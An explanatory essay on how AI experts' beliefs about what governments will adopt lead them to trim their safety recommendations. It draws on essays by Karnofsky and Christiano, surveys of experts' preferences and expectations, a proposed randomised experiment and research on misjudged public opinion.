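# How beliefs about political feasibility shape the safety recommendations AI experts make

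## The question and the terms it needs

Governments and companies take advice on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) from academic researchers, think tank and non-profit staff, and employees of AI companies. These experts have views on how dangerous AI is, which policies would reduce the danger, and what governments and companies would agree to do. An expert who expects the policy she thinks best to be rejected may recommend a milder one. Anyone who relies on her advice then has reason to ask how much her political forecast shaped the recommendation, whether it should have, and whether it also affected the level of risk she states.

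Suppose a legislative committee asks an AI researcher what it should do. She thinks it would be best to halt the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. She expects the politicians to refuse, and she has some reason to. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports President Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could hand China an edge. So she recommends reporting rules, under which companies must disclose their safety tests and notify the government of serious incidents. She believes everything she tells the committee about these rules.

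A committee member who knows only her testimony could still form false beliefs about her views. He may think she considers reporting rules enough, vote for them, and regard the matter as closed. He may think she believes a halt would do harm, because she could have asked for one and didn't, and count her among its opponents when someone else proposes it. Or he may conclude that she thinks the risk is small, because people who fear a catastrophe usually ask for more than reporting rules.

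Her case is invented, but Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described a similar one in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He wrote that the world would pause now if it were all up to him. A pause is a halt, for a set time or until a condition is met, to training more capable AI models; his would also have covered specialised chips and research on better algorithms. Yet he spent his time promoting responsible scaling policies, which are a company's own rules tying further AI development to safety measures at set capability levels. He thought people with very different views of the risk could agree on them. He foresaw two of the committee member's mistakes. Governments might take the company policies as sufficient, and readers might take his lack of campaigning for a pause as opposition to one. He tried to prevent both by stating his preference. He also put the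 chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) above 10% if developers built very advanced systems soon and on something like the current course.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) took a similar position that month in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately, but that a global pause seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk. Good company policies, he wrote, might cut the risk perhaps tenfold and still leave a lot of it. He also thought that a pause would have major costs, and that companies could defensibly continue for now if they had a good enough plan for detecting danger. His support for company policies therefore rested on more than a political forecast. Such a mix of reasons is typical of real cases and makes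 them harder to interpret than the invented one.

### Political feasibility

Political feasibility is how likely governments or companies are to adopt a policy and keep it, if people try to bring it about. The term has long been used more loosely. Dror (1969), in *The Prediction of Political Feasibility*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, gave it three linked meanings: an actor's ability to influence and carry out policies, a probability distribution for each policy option, and the range of options open at a given time. Majone (1975), in *On the Notion of Political Feasibility*, complained that analysts used the phrase imprecisely and often confused it with political cost. He wanted anyone who calls a policy infeasible to name the constraint: too few political resources, a distribution of gains and losses that others will not permit, or the institutional framework. An adviser who says that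 a halt "cannot pass" might be making any of three claims, each of which could be checked separately: that its supporters lack votes, that chip makers and investors would lose more than legislators will allow, or that no existing body has the authority to order one.

The words "if people try" matter. For Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about, and that differs from the chance that it will happen. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, gives the example of Australia invading Tuvalu. Australia almost certainly will not, but it could. Southwood and Geoffrey Brennan had therefore proposed that an outcome is feasible for an agent who would be reasonably likely to succeed if the agent tried. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turned this into a matter of degree:

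SF(O) = P(O | max A)

The scalar feasibility of an outcome is its probability given the best action available to any agent. Lawford-Smith prefers a scale to a yes-or-no test because a test weak enough to allow good but difficult proposals rules out almost nothing. With a scale, an adviser can weigh a small chance of a very good result against a large chance of a modest one.

Feasibility also depends on who is acting. In Lawford-Smith's account, other people's motives are part of an agent's circumstances and count as a "soft constraint" on success, while the agent's own reluctance does not count. A halt to AI training in the United States is quite feasible for Congress and the president, who could order one if they chose to, but much less feasible for one researcher testifying at a hearing. A senator who calls the halt infeasible may only mean that he intends to vote against it.

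Southwood points to a weakness in definitions of this kind. He imagines the swimmer Michael Phelps with a phobia of jellyfish so strong that he cannot attempt a rescue he would easily complete if he tried. The definition counts this rescue as feasible, which many people find wrong. Groups are also a problem, because each of several countries may be able to do its part in a pause even if they cannot act together. For advice on AI, it is usually enough to say whose effort the forecast assumes and to include everyone else's likely behavior in the forecast.

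A policy must also last. Karnofsky thought an American moratorium on training runs above a set amount of computing power would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at the start, if it was passed by legislation and had broad public support. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next administration was likely to overturn it, enforcement was spotty, and chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime. He feared that campaigning for a pause would lead to this second kind of partial pause, followed by a faster race, more than he feared that it would simply be refused. Beliefs about adoption therefore cover which version of a policy would be adopted as well as whether any would be.

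Technical feasibility, unlike political feasibility, is about whether a policy would work as intended once governments had the will to carry it out. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, separates the two in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that even with serious political will, restraint on algorithms would be harder than restraint on computing power, because inspectors can monitor algorithmic research less easily. Desirability is about whether the results would be good. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development a good deal, but he lists ways in which real attempts could do net harm, such as concentrating power or ceding ground to authoritarian states. An expert can reject a halt on any of these grounds, so if she says only that it is "not realistic",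 her audience cannot tell which she means.

### Trimming and strategic understatement

An expert's first-best recommendation is the policy she would choose if she were sure it would be adopted. Trimming means recommending less than she thinks best because she expects others to reject the better policy. Strategic understatement means stating a lower risk or a milder view than she holds so that others will listen. The researcher before the committee is trimming, and she would be understating only if she gave a lower probability of catastrophe than she believes when asked. Karnofsky recommended less than he thought best but did not hide what he thought, so trimming can occur without understatement. Neither practice changes the expert's private belief about the danger, unlike solution aversion, in which a person comes to doubt a problem because he dislikes the proposed remedy.

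In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Gabe describe reasoning they say they heard from many people in AI safety. These people think it would be great to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence, but that this is infeasible, so they advocate what is feasible. They expect to lose credibility on those feasible proposals if they say anything that sounds too extreme, so they choose what to say tactically while avoiding outright lies. The trimming happens when they decide to advocate what is feasible, and the rest of the reasoning is an argument for keeping quiet about it. Leahy and Gabe call the result lying because, in their view, it predictably leads people to believe false things.

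Readers who replied to the essay disagreed about what counts as lying. One pointed out that people campaign for partial cuts in nuclear arsenals without adding that world peace would be better, and nobody calls them liars. Another answered that describing company policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" implies, without any argument, that aiming for a pause is not sensible. In a third reader's impression, many advisers talk about AI-designed bioweapons, which they do fear, but leave out a takeover by AI, which they fear more. This reader considered that an omission, which becomes a lie if someone asks about takeover and the adviser plays it down. The definition of strategic understatement used here follows the third reader in requiring a statement. Silence can mislead just as badly, but it is much weaker evidence of what a person believes.

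The third sentence in Leahy and Gabe's sequence relies on the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public at a given time without listeners dismissing them. The idea goes back to Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, an American think tank. Brown recounts that in the mid-1990s Overton proposed that think tanks should work to shift the window instead of directly advocating particular policies. Colleagues named the idea after him following his death in 2003 (Lehman 2009). According to the Mackinac Center, the window's edges depend on what politicians can support without jeopardising re-election, whatever they themselves prefer. Politicians go by what is popular, or "at least their sense of it", as the Center writes elsewhere, so the window can reflect their mistaken beliefs about voters.

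A proposal can fall within the window and still be politically infeasible, since legislators can discuss a treaty respectfully for years and never ratify it. The window also moves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Much of the 2026 debate concerns pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Experts help set the window because politicians look to them to learn which proposals are serious. The window may therefore stay where it is if every expert waits for it to move before speaking.

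### The counterfactual test

An expert's belief about feasibility shaped her recommendation if changing only her belief about whether a policy would be adopted would change what she recommends. Everything else stays fixed, including her estimate of the danger, her view of what each policy would achieve, her employer and her finances. For example, the researcher might be told that the committee will pass a halt, in the form she would design, if she asks for it. If she now asks for the halt, her forecast had kept her from recommending it, but if she still asks for reporting rules, something else explains her choice.

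Few real events change only one belief. When the US government banned Anthropic's model Fable in 2026, Shapira, who wants AI development paused, welcomed the ban even if it should prove unjustified in itself, because it showed that the government could act. Someone who reasons this way would revise only their belief about adoption. Another observer might take the ban as a sign that officials had seen evidence of danger, and would then revise their beliefs about both adoption and danger.

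Comparing two experts can't isolate the effect of their beliefs about feasibility. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger publicly asks for a pause and says that voters want one. He is more hopeful about public support than Karnofsky was in 2023, and he asks for more. But he is also a different person, writing three years later about more capable AI, and any of those differences could explain the bolder request.

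Evidence of trimming therefore has to rule out several other explanations, the most important being that the expert doubts the stronger policy would work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder, though he favours preparing ways to pace it. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argues that a pause would limit alignment researchers to testing their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, and so keep them from learning what they most needed to know. Neither position would change to support for a pause even if a pause were certain to be adopted.

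An expert who asked for reporting rules one year and a ban the next may also have seen alarming new evidence about the risk in between. Pressure from employers or funders can lead experts to give mild advice even when they privately think bold advice would succeed. Commercial interest can have the same effect without pressure from anyone. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and one reader asked how much those conflicts influenced his preference for company policies over an immediate pause. His essay cannot settle that, because he could give a sincere account of his reasons even if the conflicts had made some of them easier to accept.

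Several of these explanations can apply to the same text. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei recalls the years when Anthropic, the company he heads, asked mainly for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. He writes that these measures "felt like all that was possible", which is a statement about feasibility. He also writes that early legislation ran a high risk of missing the real dangers, which is doubt about whether stronger rules would have worked. He now supports mandatory testing and a government power to block the release of models because the risks have become plain, which is a change in the evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the products that such laws would regulate. Even if Congress had been eager to legislate in 2024, Amodei would still have had his second reason for caution, so the essay alone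 does not show how much his view of what was politically possible shaped the company's recommendations.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can ask the same people which policy they want and which they expect, and measure the gap. If the gap is large, respondents may be trimming their recommendations, but to show that they are, researchers must also ask what they recommend to governments. The closest test to the counterfactual one would be an experiment in which researchers told a random half of a group of experts that a strong policy had the votes to pass, then asked all of them for advice.

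First-person admissions, such as Karnofsky's and Christiano's, give the expert's own reasons, which surveys of preferences cannot supply. But they come only from people willing to explain themselves in public, so they leave out the experts who conceal the most. Reports about unnamed colleagues, such as Leahy and Gabe's, include more of what people say in private, but outsiders cannot check them or count how many people they describe.

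The timing of a change in position can help explain it. If an organisation calls for stronger measures soon after an election, and no new evidence about the danger has come out, a political explanation becomes more likely. In AI, political shifts and alarming incidents have often come within weeks of each other, which makes it hard to tell which one prompted a change.

Comparing documents avoids part of that difficulty. When one author writes an essay on the ideal policy and a submission to a government agency in the same month, the evidence on risk is the same for both, so a weaker request in the submission needs another explanation. The author may have trimmed the request, but the agency may also have asked a narrow question, or the author may have been writing on behalf of an employer as well.

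## What AI experts want governments to do and what they expect

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the policies they favour and the policies they expect, but have seldom asked the same people about both. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues did so in mid-2024 for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), asking specialists in European AI policy to rate how probable and how desirable each of a series of possible developments was.

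### The European Policy Delphi

In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Over several rounds, the panel moves towards a shared forecast. Murray Turoff adapted the method in 1970 for policy questions, which have no single correct answer. Organisers of his version, the Policy Delphi, deliberately pick a mixed panel and try to bring out its disagreements and the assumptions behind them.

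Ojanen and colleagues emailed 203 academics, think tank staff, industry experts and officials of the European Commission and Parliament. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so there were 29 respondents, one in seven of those invited. Only three came from industry. The organisers did not show the panel detailed first-round results or ask anyone to revise an answer, so the study is closer to two linked surveys than to a classic Delphi study.

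One statement in the first round was that "robust instruments of global AI governance", in the form of treaties or international bodies, would exist by the end of the decade. Eighteen of the 21 people who rated its desirability (86%) called it desirable or very desirable. Six of the 22 who rated its probability (27%) called it likely or very likely. At least 12 panel members therefore called this outcome desirable without calling it likely.

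The statement closest to a pause was that larger and more capable models "will be severely restricted due to safety concerns" in the next few years. Three of 22 respondents (14%) thought this likely and ten thought it unlikely. Ten of 21 (48%) called it desirable, six were neutral and five called it undesirable. So about half the panel did not call severe restrictions desirable, regardless of how likely they were. One respondent objected that safety was too narrow a concern and that concentrated power was the major risk.

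The panel's average ratings for the six statements about governance, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar mechanisms for AI | 4.14 | 2.82 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source systems become central to the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
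| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger models | 3.33 | 2.68 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the most desirable options were among those the panel thought least feasible. This holds for global governance and citizen participation, but severe restriction of models was both the least probable option and the least wanted. They suggest that talk of an AI race widens the gap between what people want and what they expect, because it can make the policies they would like look like a way of losing the race.

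The responses on citizen participation come closest to showing that beliefs about feasibility affect recommendations. Respondents rated it highly and several praised it in their comments, but when they had to rank five aspects of AI governance by importance, it came last, behind transparency and fairness, safety evaluations and restrictions, control of computing power, and antitrust policy. Ojanen and colleagues write that experts prefer technical measures when forced to rank, "perhaps due to feasibility concerns".

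The ranking was very close, so the result is tentative. Summing the ranks from 21 respondents gives 59 for the winner and 66 for citizen participation, while random answers would average 63. If one respondent had moved participation from fifth place to first, it would have come second overall. Respondents also complained that the ranking questions were hard because they thought many options were equally important, and the organisers dropped such questions from the second round.

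Another, simpler explanation is that people may think citizen panels are a good idea but that chips or antitrust matter more, and would think so even if all these policies were certain to pass. The organisers asked about importance but not about the reasons for people's rankings.

Other answers suggest that these experts did not trim their recommendations much to fit what they thought likely, at least in an anonymous questionnaire. Another question in the same round asked respondents to choose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach that should be addressed during the decade. Ten of 22 chose the lack of citizen participation and ten chose the absence of global or intergovernmental bodies, even though these were the two areas where the panel's hopes most exceeded its expectations. Only the power of large American companies was chosen more often, by 12. In the second round, 80% disagreed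 that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, although Ojanen and colleagues say the panel regarded voluntary measures as more probable.

### Surveys about expectations or preferences alone

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, has more recent figures on expectations. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026, 237 of which covered every section. They recruited respondents from CFR's members and a network of foreign policy institutes, and the respondents know diplomacy better than they know AI. Of the 232 who named a field, about 40 (17%) worked in AI or computer science research.

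In the main governance question, respondents predicted "how coherent or fragmented" international AI governance would be in 2035. They moved a slider between full coherence, where all major countries follow common rules with enforcement, and full fragmentation, where each runs its own competing system. With full coherence set at 100, the median answer was 29, and more than 80% of respondents answered below 50. Only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI.

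Respondents did think these prospects could change. More than 70% said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and a similar share said the same of a binding treaty. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call an accident the "most likely trigger for change", which goes further than the survey results. Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, rated how far each event would shift their estimates if it occurred within three years, but not how likely it was to occur.

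CFR also did not ask which policies its respondents wanted. It came closest when it asked them to rank four possible worlds by how stabilising each would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, whose latest results appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, has likewise forecast whether a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. An expert could give the same forecast whether they wanted the restriction or feared it.

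An older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), has the opposite limitation. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) sent it to 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 replied in April and May 2023. They rated how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The term means companies that aim to build AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. On average, 85% agreed with each statement, and no statement drew more than 16% disagreement. Agreement reached 98% for several, including risk assessments before release and audits by third parties.

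Such broad agreement partly reflects the choice of statements, which the researchers drew from existing company practices, company plans, published proposals and conversations with colleagues. The statement on pausing in *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reads, "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected." Someone who wants an immediate halt can agree with that, and so can someone who doubts that such capabilities will ever appear. Karnofsky, who is listed as a participant, said later that year that he would prefer an immediate pause. None of the 50 statements would have let him express that preference, though he could have added it in an open field at the end.

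The GovAI statements are also mostly about companies. Two that involve governments ranked near the bottom by average agreement. Registering large training runs with a state body was 43rd, and notifying one before release was 46th. The experts may have thought these rules were unrealistic or less useful. The survey didn't ask about likelihood, so there is no way to tell which, and it would be hard to tell even if it had.

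### Effectiveness, feasibility and desirability

Two recent studies, both focused on the United States, asked about more than one of these things. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, most of whom (87%) had worked for the US government. The survey was for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. Asked whether the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 61% said yes and 10% said no. On a separate question about the effectiveness of ways to reduce catastrophic AI risks, respondents had the least confidence in international coordination, with 44% confident in it compared with about three quarters for testing and evaluation.

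These practitioners seem to want agreements more than they trust them, although one question was about weapons and the other about catastrophic risk in general. Another 14 people answered "Other" on arms control. Most gave qualified support, and some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such agreements. Those doubts softened their answers but were about technical rather than political feasibility.

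According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, anonymous respondents strongly agreed that mandatory regulation is necessary, but this "has not translated into broad public calls for the same". If so, many of them may want regulation without saying so publicly.

The survey supports this only weakly. The claim appears to rest on the 93% who favoured regulating AI's cybersecurity risks, among the 42 people who took an optional section on that subject. When asked to choose the most effective approach from a list, only 26% picked mandatory federal requirements across all sectors, while the rest of the 93% preferred standards for particular sectors or a mixture of the two. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not collect data on what the same people had said publicly. Serving officials may also stay silent for professional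 reasons unrelated to a bill's chances.

The second study, RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, was a three-round Delphi on US law and policy, run in January and February 2025. Participants judged the feasibility and desirability of 11 categories of measures. They had limited optimism about both for most options, and grew more sceptical as the rounds went on. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term, and that progress might depend on state governments and on voluntary measures by industry and non-profits.

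The participants doubted both the feasibility and the desirability of most of the measures. A legislator could easily overlook the second doubt and read that conclusion to mean that experts turn to the states and to voluntary steps only because they think Washington will not act. The low scores on both counts could mean that experts lose interest in policies they regard as hopeless, or equally that badly designed policies attract few supporters in Congress.

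### Why a gap does not show trimming

Suppose two members of the European panel both rate a global treaty as very desirable and very unlikely. One spends the next year campaigning for it because she thinks a small chance of a very good result is worth the effort. The other advises her ministry to work on technical standards instead. Only the second has adjusted her recommendation to what she thinks is politically feasible, although both gave the same answers on the questionnaire.

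Public statements can leave the same uncertainty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts a conversation at that year's World Economic Forum in which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development and worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Readers cannot tell from these opinions what either man would ask a government to do.

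Ojanen and colleagues and CFR asked what will happen, not what would happen if people tried, so the expectations in their surveys don't measure political feasibility either. An expert who thinks the United States and China could agree on a treaty, but expects neither to try, will call a treaty unlikely and still have a strong reason to recommend one.

A small gap between desirability and probability ratings could still mean that experts trimmed their answers to fit what they thought was politically feasible. Some may read "desirable" as "desirable as things stand" and allow for the politics before they answer. Others may have heard for so long that a halt is impossible that they no longer consider whether they want one. The European panel's average desirability rating for severe restriction of models was only 0.65 points above its probability rating, less than half the gap for global governance.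 Either the panel was lukewarm about restrictions on their merits, or some members had already adjusted their ratings to what seemed feasible.

### A randomised test

To run the counterfactual test as an experiment, researchers could recruit experts who advise governments on AI and show them all the same strong bill, for example one that halts training above a set amount of computing power until a regulator approves the developer's safety plan. Half the experts, chosen at random, would read that the bill has the votes to pass, and the rest would read that it will fail in committee. Each expert would then choose a recommendation to the legislature from a list that runs from reporting rules to a permanent ban.

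The effect on support for a halt would be

T = P(recommends a halt or more | told it will pass) − P(recommends a halt or more | told it will fail)

If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second recommended at least a halt, T would be 20 percentage points. Experts would be randomly assigned a version to read, so the two groups should on average have the same fears, employers and financial interests. A clearly positive T would be evidence of trimming. The list has to include measures stricter than the bill because experts who feel sure of a halt may start asking for more.

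The experts would also estimate how large the risk is, and the wording of that question matters a great deal. An unconditional estimate averages over how governments may respond, so it should be lower among experts who have just read that a halt will pass, if they think a halt would help. That difference would not be a sign of dishonesty or confusion. A conditional estimate, such as the probability of catastrophe if governments take no further action, should be the same in both groups, because a bill's chances of passing don't affect what would happen without it.

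If the conditional estimate does differ, the direction of the difference would suggest why. Experts who expect the bill to fail might state a lower risk to match the modest advice they now plan to give, which would be strategic understatement. Solution aversion would have the opposite effect, because people who dislike halts would begin to doubt the danger once a halt looked likely. To separate belief from public statement, the researchers could randomly assign half of each group to answer anonymously and the other half to sign their answers for publication. A shift that appeared only in the signed answers would suggest understatement.

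As with the ban on Fable, news that a halt will pass may change an expert's view of the danger as well as of the politics. To prevent this, the text could attribute the bill's prospects to something irrelevant, such as a bargain between party leaders over an unrelated budget. A follow-up question could check whether the two groups judge the halt's effects similarly. Another difficulty is that experts who follow Congress will not believe an invented vote count. The researchers could ask them to suppose it is real, but this would show only what people think they would advise. Or they could show the two groups different genuine forecasts, which is more realistic but would change beliefs less.

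The hardest problem may be finding enough experts. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a difference between 60% and 40% takes about 97 people in each group, or nearly 200 AI policy experts in total. The European study had 29 and GovAI's had 51. With 51 experts, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more.

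Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI experts. In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* was still proposing a plain survey of American and Chinese experts about the risks and the most promising ways to reduce them. It predicted that the answers would often contradict each other.

The closest existing design comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which members of the public compared pairs of hypothetical AI regulations, chose the one they preferred and rated their support for each. The regulations differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government or technology firms drew them up, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Researchers could show experts similar pairs, add the chance of adoption as a fourth feature, and ask which regulation they prefer and which they would recommend. Each expert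 would judge several pairs, so the study would need fewer people.

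## How accurate beliefs about political feasibility are

An expert who weakens her advice to make it politically feasible is relying on a forecast of what legislators will pass. If they would have passed a stronger bill, she weakened her advice unnecessarily. Researchers have rarely checked AI experts' political forecasts, but they have measured how well politicians, their staff, scientists and ordinary citizens judge what other people want, and the errors are often large.

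### Where the beliefs come from

Advisers learn what is feasible from polls, officials, colleagues and past defeats. Officials, in turn, hear from some groups far more than others. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites a count of the meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Of 97 meetings, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. An official who says there is no appetite for strict rules may be repeating what he heard in such meetings.

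Past defeats are hard to interpret because a bill can fail due to bad drafting, an election or one hostile committee chair. They can also mislead people after public opinion has changed. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) describe how people's perceptions of public opinion tend to lag behind actual opinion, sometimes by decades. The lag is most likely when opinion has changed recently but the law has not, because the change is then less visible. This may be the case for AI policy since 2023.

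### How a group can be wrong together

Colleagues can mislead each other about their views by staying silent. Psychologists call the resulting shared misperception pluralistic ignorance. For example, seven of ten advisers drafting a joint paper might privately like a halt to AI training. Each of the seven expects the others to find the idea naive, so none of them raises it. Each then sees that nine colleagues haven't mentioned a halt and concludes that she is nearly alone. Every further meeting where nobody brings it up strengthens the mistake.

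CeSIA's director describes a case with some of these features. Around ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading if they disagreed about a risk. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own paper. The drafters knew each other's views, but an outsider reading their text could easily conclude that these groups were not very worried. The next organisation to write a submission might take the text as a guide to what serious people say.

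This kind of mistake can also be self-fulfilling. If nobody asks for a halt, it is unlikely to pass, and an adviser who predicted that it would fail will seem to have been right. She may still have been wrong about its political feasibility, because it might have passed if people had asked for it.

People can also overestimate public support for a policy. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, a researcher described a large and persistent "false consensus effect", in which elites believe that the public thinks as they do. The researcher found less evidence that elites generally think the public is more conservative than it is. An AI safety researcher whose friends all want a pause could similarly overestimate public support for one.

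### Measured errors

American state politicians have misjudged their constituents' views, mostly in the same direction. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) surveyed about 1,800 candidates for state legislatures in October 2014, 685 of whom already held office. They asked the candidates what percentage of people in their district would agree with several statements, taken almost word for word from a national survey of 56,200 people, and compared the guesses with the answers residents of the same districts had given in that survey. In the average district, 84% of residents supported background checks for all gun sales, while the politicians' average guess was 48%.

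On all seven issues, the politicians as a group overestimated support for the conservative side. Republicans accounted for much of the error, but Democrats made it as well, and it persisted in close districts where misjudging voters could lose a candidate the seat. The politicians knew which districts were more liberal than others, but their guesses were too conservative overall. Broockman and Skovron suspect that the people who contact politicians are part of the reason. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. The error could therefore change direction as different groups organise.

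People who advise politicians make similar mistakes. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) reports six surveys from the United States and China, including one of just over 100 congressional staff. Staff who favoured regulating carbon dioxide gave higher estimates of national support than staff who opposed it, but both groups underestimated it. Another survey asked 1,054 scholars of international relations about the 2014 climate accord between the United States and China. Despite their expertise, these scholars also projected their own views onto others. Those who expected a country to keep its promises gave higher estimates of how many Americans expected it to.

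Education does not seem to make people's estimates of public support much more accurate. Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 Americans in 2021 to estimate national support for four climate policies, then compared the estimates with polling from the same year that used the same descriptions. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported each policy, while the average estimates ranged from 37% to 43%. People who had left school without a diploma were off by 28 percentage points on average, and people with doctorates were off by 27.

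The study whose participants come closest to AI policy experts is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then predicted how many of their peers would. Only 17% believed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents predicted on average that 47% would believe it.

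| Statement | Who guessed | Actual agreement | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require background checks for all gun sales | State politicians | 84% | 48% |
| Ban assault rifles | State politicians | 57% | 39% |
| Let police question anyone they suspect is in the country illegally | State politicians | 38% | 50% |
| Tax fossil fuel companies' carbon and cut other taxes | US public | 67% | 37% |
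| Generate renewable energy on public land | US public | 80% | 43% |
| Scaling existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | NLP researchers | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | NLP researchers | 82% | 53% |

Part of the error may arise simply because percentages are hard to estimate. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports on a study by Kevin Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, in which participants underestimated large shares and overestimated small ones. Both NLP results in the table fit that pattern. The NLP survey's format would have added to this effect, because respondents chose from five bands and the researchers counted the lowest as 10% and the highest as 90%.

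Drift towards the middle cannot explain all of these errors. It could bring a guess about the carbon tax down from 67% towards 50%, but not as far as 37%. The politicians' guess about assault rifles was also on the wrong side of 50%. NLP researchers underestimated by at least 12 points the support for two views that about half of them held, both about the need for built-in linguistic or expert knowledge. In these cases people misjudged which side had the majority, or how evenly opinion was split.

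The NLP researchers predicted their peers' views on regulation much more accurately. When asked whether governments should regulate the development and use of NLP systems, 41% agreed, and the average prediction was about right. But many individual predictions were far too low, with 31% of respondents expecting fewer than a fifth of their peers to agree. More confident respondents were not more accurate either. Those who called themselves completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

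Correcting such mistakes may not change much. When Mildenberger and Tingley told some Americans that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening, those Americans' support for the climate accord rose by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the study Milligan describes, telling participants that 68% of people were willing to donate to an environmental charity made them more willing to donate, but had no obvious effect on what they gave. An adviser who learns that a strict policy is popular might likewise speak of it more warmly but still recommend something else.

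### Public support for strict AI rules

The public says it wants much stricter limits on AI than experts expect. Few of the European specialists whom Ojanen and colleagues surveyed thought severe restrictions on larger models were likely, and CFR's foreign policy experts expected mostly fragmented international rules. Polls, however, find majority public support for quite drastic measures. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

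This contrast does not show that the experts are wrong, because they were asked what governments would do, not what voters want. An expert could know the polls well and still expect Congress to do nothing. Whether AI experts underestimate public support, as politicians did with gun control, is an open question that a short questionnaire could answer.

Support for a halt in polls depends heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. When it asked them to choose between the ban and mandatory safety standards, they preferred the standards by 66% to 21%. The second comparison is closer to the real decision for an adviser choosing between a halt and reporting rules, although the poll's "mandatory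 standards" meant guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control, which go well beyond reporting.

Question wording also affects how much public support a survey measures. In the 2023 edition of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. The figures add up to 108%, so at least some respondents would have agreed with either statement. In the same survey, 69% supported a six-month pause, but no such pause happened.

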